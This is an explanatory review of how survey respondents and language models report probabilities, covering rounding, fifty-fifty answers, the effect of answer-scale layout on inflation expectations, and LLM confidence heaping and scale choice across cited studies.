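| I wanted to simplify my answer | 24.1 |
| I was uncertain about my answer | 14.2 |
| I wanted to save time | 6.6 |
| Not familiar with probability or with inflation | 6.3 |
| Would rather not have answered | 3.6 |
| Another reason | 4.1 |

The German survey and the dementia survey asked different things, which could explain why only 14 percent named uncertainty in the first while nearly half gave a range in the second. A German household could say that 70 percent was its actual expectation and still, if offered a range, choose 60 to 80. People could also pick only one reason, and "my actual expectations" is more flattering than most of the others. The probabilities also had to sum to 100, which is much easier with round numbers, whatever one believes.

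Dovern and Glas also measured uncertainty by how widely each household spread its probabilities across the possible inflation rates. Households that used more round numbers had wider spreads. But those who said they had rounded out of uncertainty had almost the same average spread as the other rounders. The difference was 0.02 percentage points after adjusting for age, income and similar factors, compared with an average spread of 1.64 points. People who said they were unfamiliar with probability had the widest spreads.

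Uncertainty can cause rounding. In a 2014 laboratory experiment by Ruud and colleagues, cited by Dovern and Glas, people rounded more when they were made less certain, though the task did not involve expectations about the future. But many people also round for convenience, so an analyst can't treat a round number as a measure of how unsure someone is. The spread of a household's probabilities is not a clean measure of uncertainty either, because it depends heavily on the intervals printed on the scale.

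### How the intervals change the answer

Schwarz and colleagues showed in 1985 that when people pick one interval from a list, shifting the intervals can change their answers. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, tested whether the same happens when people spread probabilities over all the intervals. They started from the scale in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's consumer survey. Eight of its ten intervals cover inflation rates from −12 to 12 percent, and there is an open interval at each end. They then shifted, stretched or squeezed this scale for different random groups of about 100 Americans in December 2021, when inflation was around 7 percent.

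| Scale | Average expected inflation (percent) | Average uncertainty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.56 | 3.08 |
| Shifted down by 12 points | −0.32 | 3.78 |
| Shifted down by 4 points | 4.31 | 3.30 |
| Shifted up by 4 points | 6.59 | 3.38 |
| Shifted up by 12 points | 8.15 | 3.54 |
| Squeezed to a quarter of the width | 2.61 | 1.07 |
| Squeezed to half the width | 4.55 | 1.84 |
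| Stretched to twice the width | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Stretched to four times the width | 10.98 | 8.85 |

Uncertainty here is the standard deviation of each person's probabilities. Doubling the width of the intervals roughly doubled it, apparently because people used about six intervals whichever scale they saw. If they had copied a fixed belief onto the scale, they would have used fewer intervals when the intervals were wider. For example, someone who expects inflation between 0 and 8 percent needs three intervals on the original scale but only one on the widest.

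The most striking figure in the table, −0.32 percent, depends partly on an assumption. It comes from a scale that puts all positive inflation rates into a single open interval, so the researchers had to assume how far that interval extends. The average probability that people gave to falling prices doesn't depend on this assumption. It was 9 percent on the original scale, 36 percent when the researchers shifted the scale down by 12 points, and 3 percent when they shifted it up by 12.

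Splitting intervals had an effect even when the scale covered the same range. On the original scale, two of the ten intervals lie between −2 and 2 percent, and people gave them a combined probability of 13.0 percent. When four of twelve intervals covered the same ground, the figure was 17.3 percent, and with six of fourteen it was 20.5. A simple formula, which is not part of the researchers' own analysis, fits these averages well:

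$$\text{reported probability} = (1-w)\,b + w\,\frac{k}{n},$$

where *b* is the probability people would give without any influence from the layout, *k* is the number of intervals in the range, *n* is the total number of intervals, and *w* is the weight of the layout. The figures for two and six intervals give *w* = 0.33 and *b* = 9.6 percent, and the formula then predicts 17.3 percent for four intervals, as observed. With groups this small, a match that close is partly luck. But the same weight also does well on a different range. When Becker and colleagues merged the intervals between −8 and 8 percent, the probability of that range fell from 68.5 to 58.9 percent, and the formula predicts 59.8. On average, then, about a third of the answer came from an even division among the intervals on offer.

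The scale seems to have changed how people reported their views more than the views themselves. Right after the probability question, the same people said whether they expected inflation or deflation and gave a single best guess for the rate. The shifted scales had no statistically clear effect on either answer. In the group that gave falling prices an average probability of 36 percent, nearly everyone still said they expected prices to rise. With groups of 100, the study could have missed a modest effect on the best guess, but probably not one as large as the effect on the probabilities.

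The Bundesbank repeated two of the tests in June 2022 with 4,094 German households. Shifting the scale up by 4 points cut the probability households gave to falling prices to 52 percent of its original level, compared with 63 percent in the American survey. Splitting the central intervals raised the probability they gave to inflation between −2 and 2 percent by a factor of 1.54, compared with 1.57. Americans with more education, better financial knowledge or knowledge of the central bank's inflation target were mostly just as susceptible to these effects as other Americans.

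These effects matter because several central banks use such scales to track public expectations. Becker, Dürsch and Eife (2026) warn in *Measuring inflation expectations*, the published version of the study, that these scales can create changes in reported uncertainty that don't reflect people's beliefs. In *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales*, Becker, Duersch and colleagues found such distortions in real survey data from 2022 and 2023, when inflation was high and scales centered on zero no longer suited what households expected.

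### Very small probabilities

When people answer in whole percentages, someone who believes that an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance must either call it impossible or overstate it a hundredfold. Researchers therefore developed a scale that enlarges the section from 0 to 1 percent. It reduced the number of 50 percent answers, but critics objected that the enlarged section draws people toward low answers. A later online version first shows everyone an ordinary line, then enlarges the bottom only for those who answer between 0 and 1 percent. Bruine de Bruin and Carman report that this version produced fewer zeros and that its answers better predicted people's attitudes and reported behavior. So at least some people who answer zero have a small probability in mind and round it down because the scale is too coarse.

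Asking for odds can change the answer far more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity will go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of known probabilities and then answered in the form "1 in X." The median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

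The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. The examples ranged from a coin flip to the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The median answer of 1 in 15 million is close to the last of these. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely may have looked for the rarest event on the list and given a slightly lower probability. The percentage format also influences answers, since a person who wants to express "very unlikely" in whole percentages will probably say 1 or 5.

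*Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a separate survey of 395 Americans, also found a median of 5 percent, for extinction within 100 years. The two surveys may agree only because they share a format. Nobody can check either figure against outcomes, so the size of the gap mainly shows that many respondents had no firm number in mind.

It is unclear how far this applies to people who have thought about the subject. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team and expected it to be smaller among experts and experienced forecasters. Testing that would require giving both groups the same examples in both formats.

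## Whether language models give fifty percent answers

The excess of 50s is the best-known distortion in percent-chance surveys. When researchers asked people and language models the same questions about everyday events, the models, unlike the people, rarely answered near the middle of the scale. Models do answer near 50 on some other kinds of question, such as forecasts. But nobody appears to have published how often any recent model answers exactly 50, so it is hard to tell whether these are estimates or fifty-fifty answers.

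### The same questions for people and models

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbCOPA, a set of 210 questions. Each describes a situation and asks how likely a possible effect is, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the questions describe the same drought. One asks how likely it is that the crops perish, and the other asks how likely it is that the water becomes contaminated. The questions come in pairs because the researchers took them from COPA, an older reasoning test that asks which of two effects is more plausible.

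The researchers recruited 328 native English speakers, who each rated up to 30 effects by moving a slider. A guide beneath the slider named parts of the scale, such as "unlikely" for 16 to 34 and "somewhat likely" for 51 to 65. Only 0, 50 and 100 had their own labels, and the label for 50 was "totally even chance". Five practice questions with feedback showed people how to use the low, middle and high parts of the scale. Between 25 and 30 people rated each effect.

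Kamath and colleagues gave the same guide to eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and asked each model every question 30 times. The models, which include GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all came out in 2025.

People's ratings clustered near 0, near 100 and in the middle, with many others in between. The models' ratings clustered only toward the two ends. GPT-5 used the middle more than the other models did, but it also rarely gave a number close to 50. Models and people mostly agreed about effects that people rated very likely or very unlikely, and disagreed most about effects that people rated in the middle. A second group of people, by contrast, gave about the same median ratings as the first across the whole scale.

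People answered with a slider, while the models typed a number. This difference probably doesn't explain why the models gave fewer 50s. In Bruine de Bruin and Carman's experiment, people who typed gave more 50s than people who clicked on a line, so typing should have led the models to give more 50s.

Changing the models' settings did not restore the missing answers near the middle of the scale. On a sample of 30 questions, raising the reasoning effort never made a statistically significant difference to a model's median answer. Raising the temperature made answers more varied, but many responses turned into endless random text before the answers varied as much as people's do. Telling the model to answer as a particular person, such as a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit, sometimes added a little variation.

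A model's answers to a given question almost always varied less than people's did. But this compares one model asked 30 times with about 28 different people, and one person asked 30 times would presumably also vary less than 28 people do. Pooling the answers of all eight models makes the comparison fairer, and the pooled answers were closer to the human ones, though still clearly different. Kamath and colleagues also tried a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, but left it out of the main results because it typically gave the same number all 30 times and seldom showed any reasoning.

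### Too many fifties and too few

A model with a missing middle gives numbers far from 50 even when the evidence is roughly balanced, which is a different fault from giving too many 50s. Under the Brier score, saying 85 about an event with an even chance adds 0.12 to the expected penalty, not much less than the 0.16 for saying 50 about an event with a 10 percent chance. But the 85 could persuade someone to act on evidence that isn't there, whereas the misplaced 50 only leaves out information. The two faults also call for opposite corrections. An analyst who suspects fifty-fifty answers may want to spread the 50s out or discard them, but would correct a missing middle by moving extreme answers toward 50.

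A shortage of answers near 50 is also harder to establish than an excess. A simple chart of the answers shows a cluster at 50, but a shortage there is a fault only if some of the questions deserve an answer near 50. ProbCOPA's questions have no correct answers, so people's ratings are the only standard for judging this.

Those ratings are least reliable near 50. Kamath and colleagues found that whenever the median rating for an effect was near 50, individual ratings were widely scattered. A median of 50 can come from some people who say 30, others who say 70, and a few who say 50 because they have no idea. The task offered no "don't know" option, and the special label for 50 may have drawn attention to that number.

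To check that their results were repeatable, the researchers collected ratings from a new group, and the averages correlated at 0.98 with the original ones. However, a steady share of fifty-fifty answers would be just as repeatable. People also took somewhat longer over the effects they disagreed about, which counts against careless clicking on the midpoint, but someone can think hard about a question and still have no estimate. Some of the human answers in the middle may therefore be the fifty-fifty answers that survey researchers try to remove, and a model that matched people perfectly would reproduce them. The paper shows the overall distribution of ratings but doesn't give the share at exactly 50, which anyone could count from the released data.

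### Where answers near 50 return

Models do answer near the middle when they make forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 questions about future events. The median and most common forecasts were both close to 50 percent. With the plainest prompt, forecasts were on average 13 percentage points away from 50 percent.

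Many of these forecasts near 50 percent may have been sensible. One question asked whether a French weather station would record a higher average temperature on December 15 than on December 8. Without a weather report, nobody can do much better than to answer 50 percent. Forecasts were closest to 50 on questions like this one, which came from databases of weather, economic and financial figures. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning moved their forecasts to an average of 20 points from 50 and made them less accurate. Asking them to reason step by step moved the average to 17 points from 50 with no loss of accuracy, so some of the plain forecasts were closer to 50 than they needed to be.

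The same experiment suggests that when models have no way to decline a question they otherwise would, they usually give an ordinary-looking number rather than 50. One of its 38 prompts told the models to give no forecast if they believed they could not forecast the question, and they declined about 40 percent of the time. If they would have answered exactly 50 to all of those questions under the plain prompt, and their other answers had stayed the same, leaving out the 50s would have raised the average distance from the midpoint from 13 to about 22 points. It rose only to 15. This calculation is rough, but if it is right, an evaluator can't find the answers a model would have declined to give by looking for a cluster at 50.

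Forecasts from newer models also look cautious, but the published figures give little evidence of how often the models answer exactly 50. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude models, up to Opus 4.6, on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and described their predictions as hedged. The models' Brier scores were around 0.19 for events after their training data ended. That is better than the 0.25 for answering 50 every time, but a model could still score 0.19 by answering exactly 50 on half the questions if its scores on the other half averaged 0.13. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from fifteen models, including GPT-5.4, but concentrates on their accuracy and how best to combine them.

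*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) provides more direct evidence of caution. It compares models' forecasts with betting-market prices for events that later happened. The models could see the prices but rarely gave an equally extreme probability when the market was nearly certain. Part of this caution could come from looking only at events that happened, since any forecaster who knows less than the market will tend to give those events lower probabilities.

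Models also give middling answers when they have little information about a person. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, had a small model, Qwen3-14B, predict how people had answered a European survey of the over-50s. When the model received only seven facts about each person, such as age, country and income, its predictions of their stated chance of living to a certain age clustered around 30, 50 and 80 percent. Most people gave either low or high answers for their chance of working full time after 63, but the model's predictions clustered in the middle. When it also received about 175 of each person's other survey answers, its predictions came closer to the pattern of people's actual answers.

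Predictions in the middle can be reasonable here. If half of the people with a certain background answer 0 and the other half answer 100, then 50 is the guess with the smallest expected squared error, even though none of them would say it. Because the model is predicting someone's answer rather than stating its own probability, the 50s in this study are weak evidence of fifty-fifty answers. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on similar tasks, such as predicting a person's reported chance of losing their job. It measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the person's own, which doesn't show whether the models reproduced people's 50s.

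Fifty percent is often the right answer for coins and other chance devices, but most of the evidence concerns token probabilities rather than stated ones. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) describes a sentence in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. GPT-4o gave a 99.7 percent probability that the next word was "red". GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, always favored the color with more marbles. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat answered "heads" every time they simulated a coin flip.

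None of this shows what the models would say if asked for a percent chance. A model can work out that 99 marbles in 197 is 50.3 percent and still write "red" whenever it has to name a color. The same caution applies to *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), in which people split almost evenly over many statements while most models gave "yes" a probability near 0 or 1. An even split means that people disagreed, and each may have been quite sure.

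Finally, some 50s come from the evaluator's software. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), the program recorded a probability of 0.5 whenever it could not find one in the model's reply. In stored results, these entries look the same as fifty-fifty answers, so anyone counting 50s needs to check for them first.

### Why models might avoid the middle

One possible cause is the later training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, after its initial training on text. Kamath and colleagues point out that reasoning models learn largely from mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers, which might favor firm conclusions. Kensho found that much of the concentration on a single word appears after training to follow instructions. But the models that gave cautious forecasts had also had this later training, so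 it can't push every answer toward 0 or 100. A better test would be to give the same model ProbCOPA before and after the later training and compare the numbers it writes.

The kind of uncertainty may also matter. People can be unsure because they lack knowledge, as with the size of an ocean, or because the outcome depends on chance, as with a football match. In *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Ulkumen found that people give more extreme probabilities when they see a question as a matter of knowledge. In one study, 205 people each answered six questions drawn from twelve topics. They also rated each question from 1 to 7, with higher ratings if it seemed more about knowledge and less about chance. These are the results for seven of the topics.

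| Topic | Knowledge rating | Average distance from 50 (points) | Answers of 0 or 100 (percent) | Answers of exactly 50 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of US states | 6.09 | 28 | 27 | 9 |
| Size of oceans | 5.74 | 36 | 41 | 4 |
| Crime rates | 4.53 | 31 | 13 | 7 |
| Rainfall | 3.14 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Presidential election | 2.95 | 16 | 5 | 13 |
| Baseball | 2.49 | 12 | 2 | 41 |
| Football | 2.49 | 10 | 0 | 49 |

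The researchers describe the effect with a formula. If a person rates the strength of two alternatives as $s_A$ and $s_B$, the odds they give to A are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{s_A}{s_B}\right)^k,$$

where *k* measures how strongly the person's answer responds to a difference in strength. In another of their studies, *k* was about 1.7 for basketball games and 3.4 for the size of US states. When one side seems twice as strong as the other, those values give probabilities of 77 and 91 percent. When the two sides seem equally strong, the formula gives 50 percent whatever the value of *k*.

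This could explain why models give extreme answers in ProbCOPA and cautious ones in forecasts. A question about the effect of a drought reads like a test of knowledge, while a question about next week's weather plainly involves chance. The human evidence supports only part of this explanation. When Tannenbaum and colleagues changed how people saw the same kind of question, answers moved toward or away from 50, but the share at exactly 50 barely changed. For example, people gave more extreme answers about which of two cities had more rain on average last year than about which had more on a random day. But 15 percent of answers to the first question and 16 percent to the second were exactly 50.

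Many of the 50s about sports may instead have come from people who didn't follow the sport and had no idea who would win. Basketball fans gave 50 as their answer to only 18 percent of basketball questions, while the general sample gave it to between 37 and 49 percent of questions about baseball, football and soccer. This comparison is rough because the sports differ.

The choice of questions also contributes. COPA's writers made one effect in each pair more plausible than the other, which probably left few effects that are about as likely as not. The test has been public since 2011, so models may have seen its questions in training, along with answers that mark one effect in each pair as right. This could push their ratings of the two effects apart, although Kamath and colleagues doubt it matters much because the task is different. The shortage of balanced questions can help explain why ProbCOPA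 produces fewer middling answers than forecasting does, but not why people and models differ on the same questions. Later training and the knowledge-like wording of the questions are both plausible causes of that difference, and the existing experiments can't separate them.

### Giving models the original test

A version of Fischhoff and De Bruin's experiment for language models would use both open questions and listed scales, and would test each format on events whose probability the model can determine and on events whose probability it can't.

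The events should be ones for which 50 is clearly too high. For example, the question could be whether a particular lamp from an invented factory will fail within a year. The knowable version of the prompt would state that 8 percent of the factory's lamps fail within a year, and the unknowable version would omit that figure. A model could still infer that most lamps last longer than a year, so an answer of 50 would be a sign of a fifty-fifty answer. Half the prompts would ask for any number from 0 to 100, and half would list the permitted answers, including several small ones.

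If *F* is the share of answers at exactly 50, the quantity of interest is

$$D = (F_{\text{open, unknowable}} - F_{\text{listed, unknowable}}) - (F_{\text{open, knowable}} - F_{\text{listed, knowable}}).$$

A clearly positive *D* would mean that open questions produce extra 50s mainly when the model lacks the information to answer, as the fifty-fifty explanation predicts. If 50s were equally common in both formats, a general pull toward the middle would be a more likely source than the phrase "fifty-fifty".

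Such an experiment needs many different events, because asking about one lamp 30 times mostly measures how often the model repeats its answer. If the share of 50s were 20 percent for open questions about unknowable events and 10 percent in the other three groups, the experiment would need roughly 340 separate events per group to detect the difference reliably. Using the same events in both formats could reduce that number.

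Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. The first is an extra set of prompts that allows the model to answer "don't know", which should remove many of the 50s if the model uses 50 to mean that. The second is a set of questions about fair coins, which would show whether the model answers 50 when 50 is correct. Without these questions, a model that never answers 50 would seem not to use it for "don't know", when it might only be avoiding the middle of the scale, as in ProbCOPA.

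## Rounding by language models and the choice of answer scale

When language models state their confidence in their own answers, most of the numbers they give are 90, 95 or 100. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence mostly lay between 80 and 100 percent, usually in multiples of 5. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured this heaping in newer models and tested whether a different answer scale would give better information.

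### A few favorite values

Dai and Wang asked six models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge; 1,319 math word problems from GSM8K; and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. After each answer, the model gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). All figures except the favorite answer and the number of distinct values are percentages.

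| Model | Favorite answer | Share giving it | Share giving the top three values | Distinct values used | Multiples of 5 | Accuracy at the favorite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1 | 85.3 | 21 | 94.2 | 85 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6 | 78.2 | 28 | 88.7 | 79 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9 | 81.5 | 24 | 90.1 | 76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2 | 88.6 | 19 | 92.1 | 83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8 | 90.3 | 15 | 95.3 | 71 |
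| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4 | 92.1 | 17 | 96.5 | 79 |

People also prefer multiples of 5, and by this measure they round slightly more than the models do. On the questions from the Health and Retirement Study, 1 or 2 percent of people's answers were not multiples of 5, compared with 4 to 11 percent of the models' answers. The models are unusual because nearly all their answers fall on two or three values.

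Some of that concentration is reasonable, since the models got most of the questions right and should have been fairly confident. But heaping also occurs when many of the statements being judged are false. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B short texts that each fit exactly one of three labels, and asked for the probability that a given label applied or did not apply. Its 960 answers took only eight values, and 70 percent of the answers were either 0.05 or 0.95.

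Low accuracy at a model's favorite value is not enough to show that the value is a default, though Dai and Wang treat it as a sign of one. A model that estimated carefully but always too high would also be right less often than it claimed. A better test is whether answers at the favorite value are more accurate than the model's answers as a whole. Within each question set, they were more accurate by only 1 to 9 percentage points.

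The heaping also hardly changed when the questions got harder. GPT-5.2 was right on 85 percent of the MMLU questions, 78 percent of the math problems and 74 percent of the TruthfulQA questions, but it answered 95 on 41, 43 and 42 percent of them, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 82 percent on MMLU to 70 percent on TruthfulQA, while its share of 100s rose from 66 to 70 percent.

However, some of the published figures can't be right. Dai and Wang also report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. But if Gemini stated 100 for 68 percent of its answers, and those were hardly more accurate than the rest, then about two thirds of its right answers and two thirds of its wrong ones are tied at 100. Even a perfect ordering of the remaining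 answers would then give an AUROC of only about 0.6. The figures for Qwen3-30B are inconsistent in the same way. Other researchers have found the heaping independently, so it is not in doubt, but any result about how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones needs to be replicated.

Each model had the same favorite value on all three question sets, so its rounding looks stable. Fewer than half of survey respondents stayed in the same rounding category from one survey round to the next, but this doesn't show that models round more consistently than people. The survey rounds were two years apart, whereas the models answered similar questions under nearly the same prompt.

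The scores that models favor can also change with the task. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when rating summaries from 1 to 100, favored 90 and 95 and almost never gave a score below 60. In *CBEval* (2024), models grading student essays out of 100 favored 65.

Survey respondents often use finer gradations near the ends of the scale than in the middle. It is hard to tell whether models do the same, because they give few answers in the middle when stating confidence. For GPT-5.2, the central 90 percent of answers spanned only about 12 points of the scale.

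### Scales with unusual ends

Dai and Wang changed the ends of the scale to test whether models answer according to the scale or just repeat familiar numbers. In one version, the scale ran from 0 to 97, with 97 labeled as absolute certainty. If Gemini had been writing 100 to express certainty, it should have switched to 97. Yet 93.8 percent of its answers were still multiples of 5, so at most about 6 percent can have been 97. Gemini apparently kept to round numbers instead of using the number that the prompt defined as certainty, which is the study's clearest evidence that the numerals themselves affect the answers.

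The models found a scale from 3 to 38 even harder. Only seven of its 36 whole numbers are multiples of 5, but they made up 58 to 68 percent of answers, depending on the model. Between 9 percent (GPT-5.2) and 21 percent (Qwen3-30B) of answers were well outside the permitted range. On scales about 72 points wide with unusual endpoints, such as 14 to 86, multiples of 5 still made up 69 to 83 percent of answers.

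Dai and Wang also kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 or 60. On a scale from 60 to 100, someone who is 95 percent sure should answer 98, because 98 lies 95 percent of the way up. Raising the bottom to 20 made little difference. With the bottom at 60, the models' answers clustered near the top. The central 90 percent of GPT-5.2's answers covered about 3 points, compared with 12 on the original scale. If the spread had shrunk in proportion to the scale, it would have been about 5 points.

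People and the models err differently when the scale changes. In Becker and colleagues' inflation experiment, people kept using about six intervals, however wide the intervals were. The models used a smaller share of the scale when it ran only from 60 to 100.

### The case for a 0–20 scale

Dai and Wang's main recommendation is to ask for confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100. They base it on a measure called meta-d', which describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. To compute it, they choose a cutoff and count every answer above it as high confidence. If *H* is the share of right answers with high confidence and *F* is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, then

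$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones have high confidence, meta-d' is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. If the two shares are equal, it is zero, and confidence carries no information.

The efficiency ratio is meta-*d'* divided by *d'*. In psychology, *d'* measures how well a person does the original task, such as telling whether a faint tone was present. A ratio of 1 then means that the person's confidence reflects all the information behind their answers. Dai and Wang's formulas compute both measures from the model's stated confidence, with different cutoffs, so their ratio is harder to interpret.

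The ratio was highest on the 0–20 scale for every model, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they added for this test.

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-30B | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

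GPT-5.2 gained little, with its meta-d' rising from 1.84 to 1.92. If 30 percent of wrong answers have high confidence, this increase raises the share of right answers with high confidence from 90.6 to 91.9 percent. The other models' ratios rose by 0.05 to 0.08.

It is also unclear why a 0–20 scale should help. Its 21 steps correspond to the multiples of 5 on a percentage scale, which the models already used about nine times in ten. The shorter scale therefore rules out few of their answers and adds no new level of confidence. It could still help if a model that writes "95" by default has no such habit with "19".

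The gain could instead come from the choice of cutoff. Dai and Wang convert every answer to a fraction of the scale and use cutoffs of 0.90 and 0.95, but their tables don't show which one produced the figures. An answer exactly at the cutoff counts as low confidence, so with the 0.95 cutoff, GPT-5.2's most common answer just misses high confidence. A slight upward shift would reclassify a large share of its answers.

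Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. On the 0–100 scale, it writes 100 for 20 right answers and 2 wrong ones, 95 for 48 right and 6 wrong, and 90 for the rest. If only confidence above 0.95 counts as high, then *H*, the share of right answers given with high confidence, is 25 percent, *F*, the same share for wrong answers, is 10 percent, and meta-d' is 0.61. On the 0–20 scale, suppose the model writes 20 wherever it previously wrote 100 or 95. Then *H* is 85 percent, *F* is 40 percent and meta-d' is 1.29. The score more than doubles, even though the model now distinguishes two levels of confidence instead of three.

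GPT-5.2's answers shifted when the scale changed from 0–100 to 0–20. On MMLU, 41 percent of its answers on the old scale were 95, which converts to 19. If it had simply converted its answers, at most 59 percent could have been 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, but 61 percent were. This doesn't prove that the cutoff created the gain, but it rules out simple conversion, under which the cutoff would make no difference.

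Dai and Wang also report that ECE, which doesn't use these cutoffs, was lower on the 0–20 scale for all six main models. The size of that improvement depends heavily on how they sorted the answers into bins. With ten bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 to 0.054. With bins that each held the same number of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. LLaMA-4-Maverick's improvement also shrank, from 0.033 to 0.003.

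The gain in the efficiency ratio was the same at three temperatures and under two alternative prompts, but those checks used the same kind of cutoff. AUROC would be a fairer test because it needs no cutoff, but the published tables include it only for the 0–100 scale.

### Smaller scales when the right answer is known

The 0–20 scale's numbers could be worse as probabilities even if they separate right answers from wrong ones better. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested small scales on problems whose correct probabilities follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For example, suppose 10 percent of people have a condition, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but also flags 10 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 90 sick and 90 healthy people test positive, so someone with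 a positive result has a 50 percent chance of being sick, which is 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 13.

Jhang gave 16 such stories to four models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B and Spark X2.6. The stories stated their figures either as percentages or as counts of people, and the models answered on scales of 0–100, 0–13 or 0–15. Jhang converted all answers to percentages and measured how far they were from the correct ones. The average error on the 0–13 and 0–15 scales was higher than on the 0–100 scale by these amounts, in percentage points.

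| Figures in the story | 0–13 scale | 0–15 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | +6.8 | +6.8 |
| Counts | +8.2 | +11.5 |

The steps on a 0–13 scale are 7.7 percentage points apart, so rounding to the nearest one moves an answer by only about 1.9 points on average. Most of the extra error must come from something else, such as trouble converting a percentage to an unfamiliar scale.

The small scales did sharply reduce apparent copying from the stories. When the stories used percentages, 31 percent of responses on the 0–100 scale repeated a number from the story, compared with 1 or 2 percent on the small scales. Jhang counted any repeated number, round or not, so this is a test of copying, not rounding. The drop doesn't show that the models relied less on the numbers they had read, because a model can't repeat "90" on a scale that stops at 13. When Jhang converted the answers to percentages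 before looking for matches, there was no detectable difference between the scales.

An earlier, exploratory experiment gave mixed results. It allowed decimals and averaged over several ways of asking. Each figure below is the average error in percentage points on similar problems, based on 32 answers.

| Model | 0–7 | 0–13 | 0–15 | 0–23 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 10.5 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
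| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 19.0 | 19.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B | 23.8 | 21.5 | 23.1 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 | 21.4 | 25.6 | 27.3 | 32.9 |

Smaller scales helped Qwen3-8B considerably and hurt Gemma. A fifth model, gpt-oss-120b, reasons before it answers, and its average error stayed below half a percentage point on every scale. On a second task, combining the success rates of two groups, all five models did best with the 0–100 scale.

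Jhang's study and Dai and Wang's measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A model that always reported half the correct probability could score well on separating likely from unlikely events, because it would rank them perfectly, but badly on Jhang's measure, because most of its answers would be far off. The 0–20 scale is also easier to use than 0–13, since a model can convert a percentage to 0–20 by dividing by 5, while 0–13 requires awkward fractions. Jhang did not test 0–20, and most of the models in that study were small or ran without step-by-step reasoning.

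The choice of scale depends on how the evaluator will use the numbers. A system that sends its least confident answers to a human only needs to rank its answers well, so a 0–20 scale may be worth trying. For a forecast or a medical risk, the size of the number matters, and neither study gives a reason to abandon percentages.

### Probabilities close to zero

Whole percentages are too coarse for very small probabilities, but a language model can write decimals if the prompt allows them. Jhang described a man who spends his weekends hiking and watching birds, and asked a GPT-6.1 model how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. The model answered 2 percent, and when asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent. This one case shows that a model can make fine distinctions near zero, but not how often models do so or whether the distinctions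 are accurate.

Some systems limit the possible answers by design. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, returns probabilities directly instead of writing text, and gives them to two decimal places. In the study by Li and colleagues, all 4,320 of its yes/no answers lay between 0.01 and 0.99. Li and colleagues also cite Rafe and Das, who found that Jev never returned 0 in 2.4 million answers.

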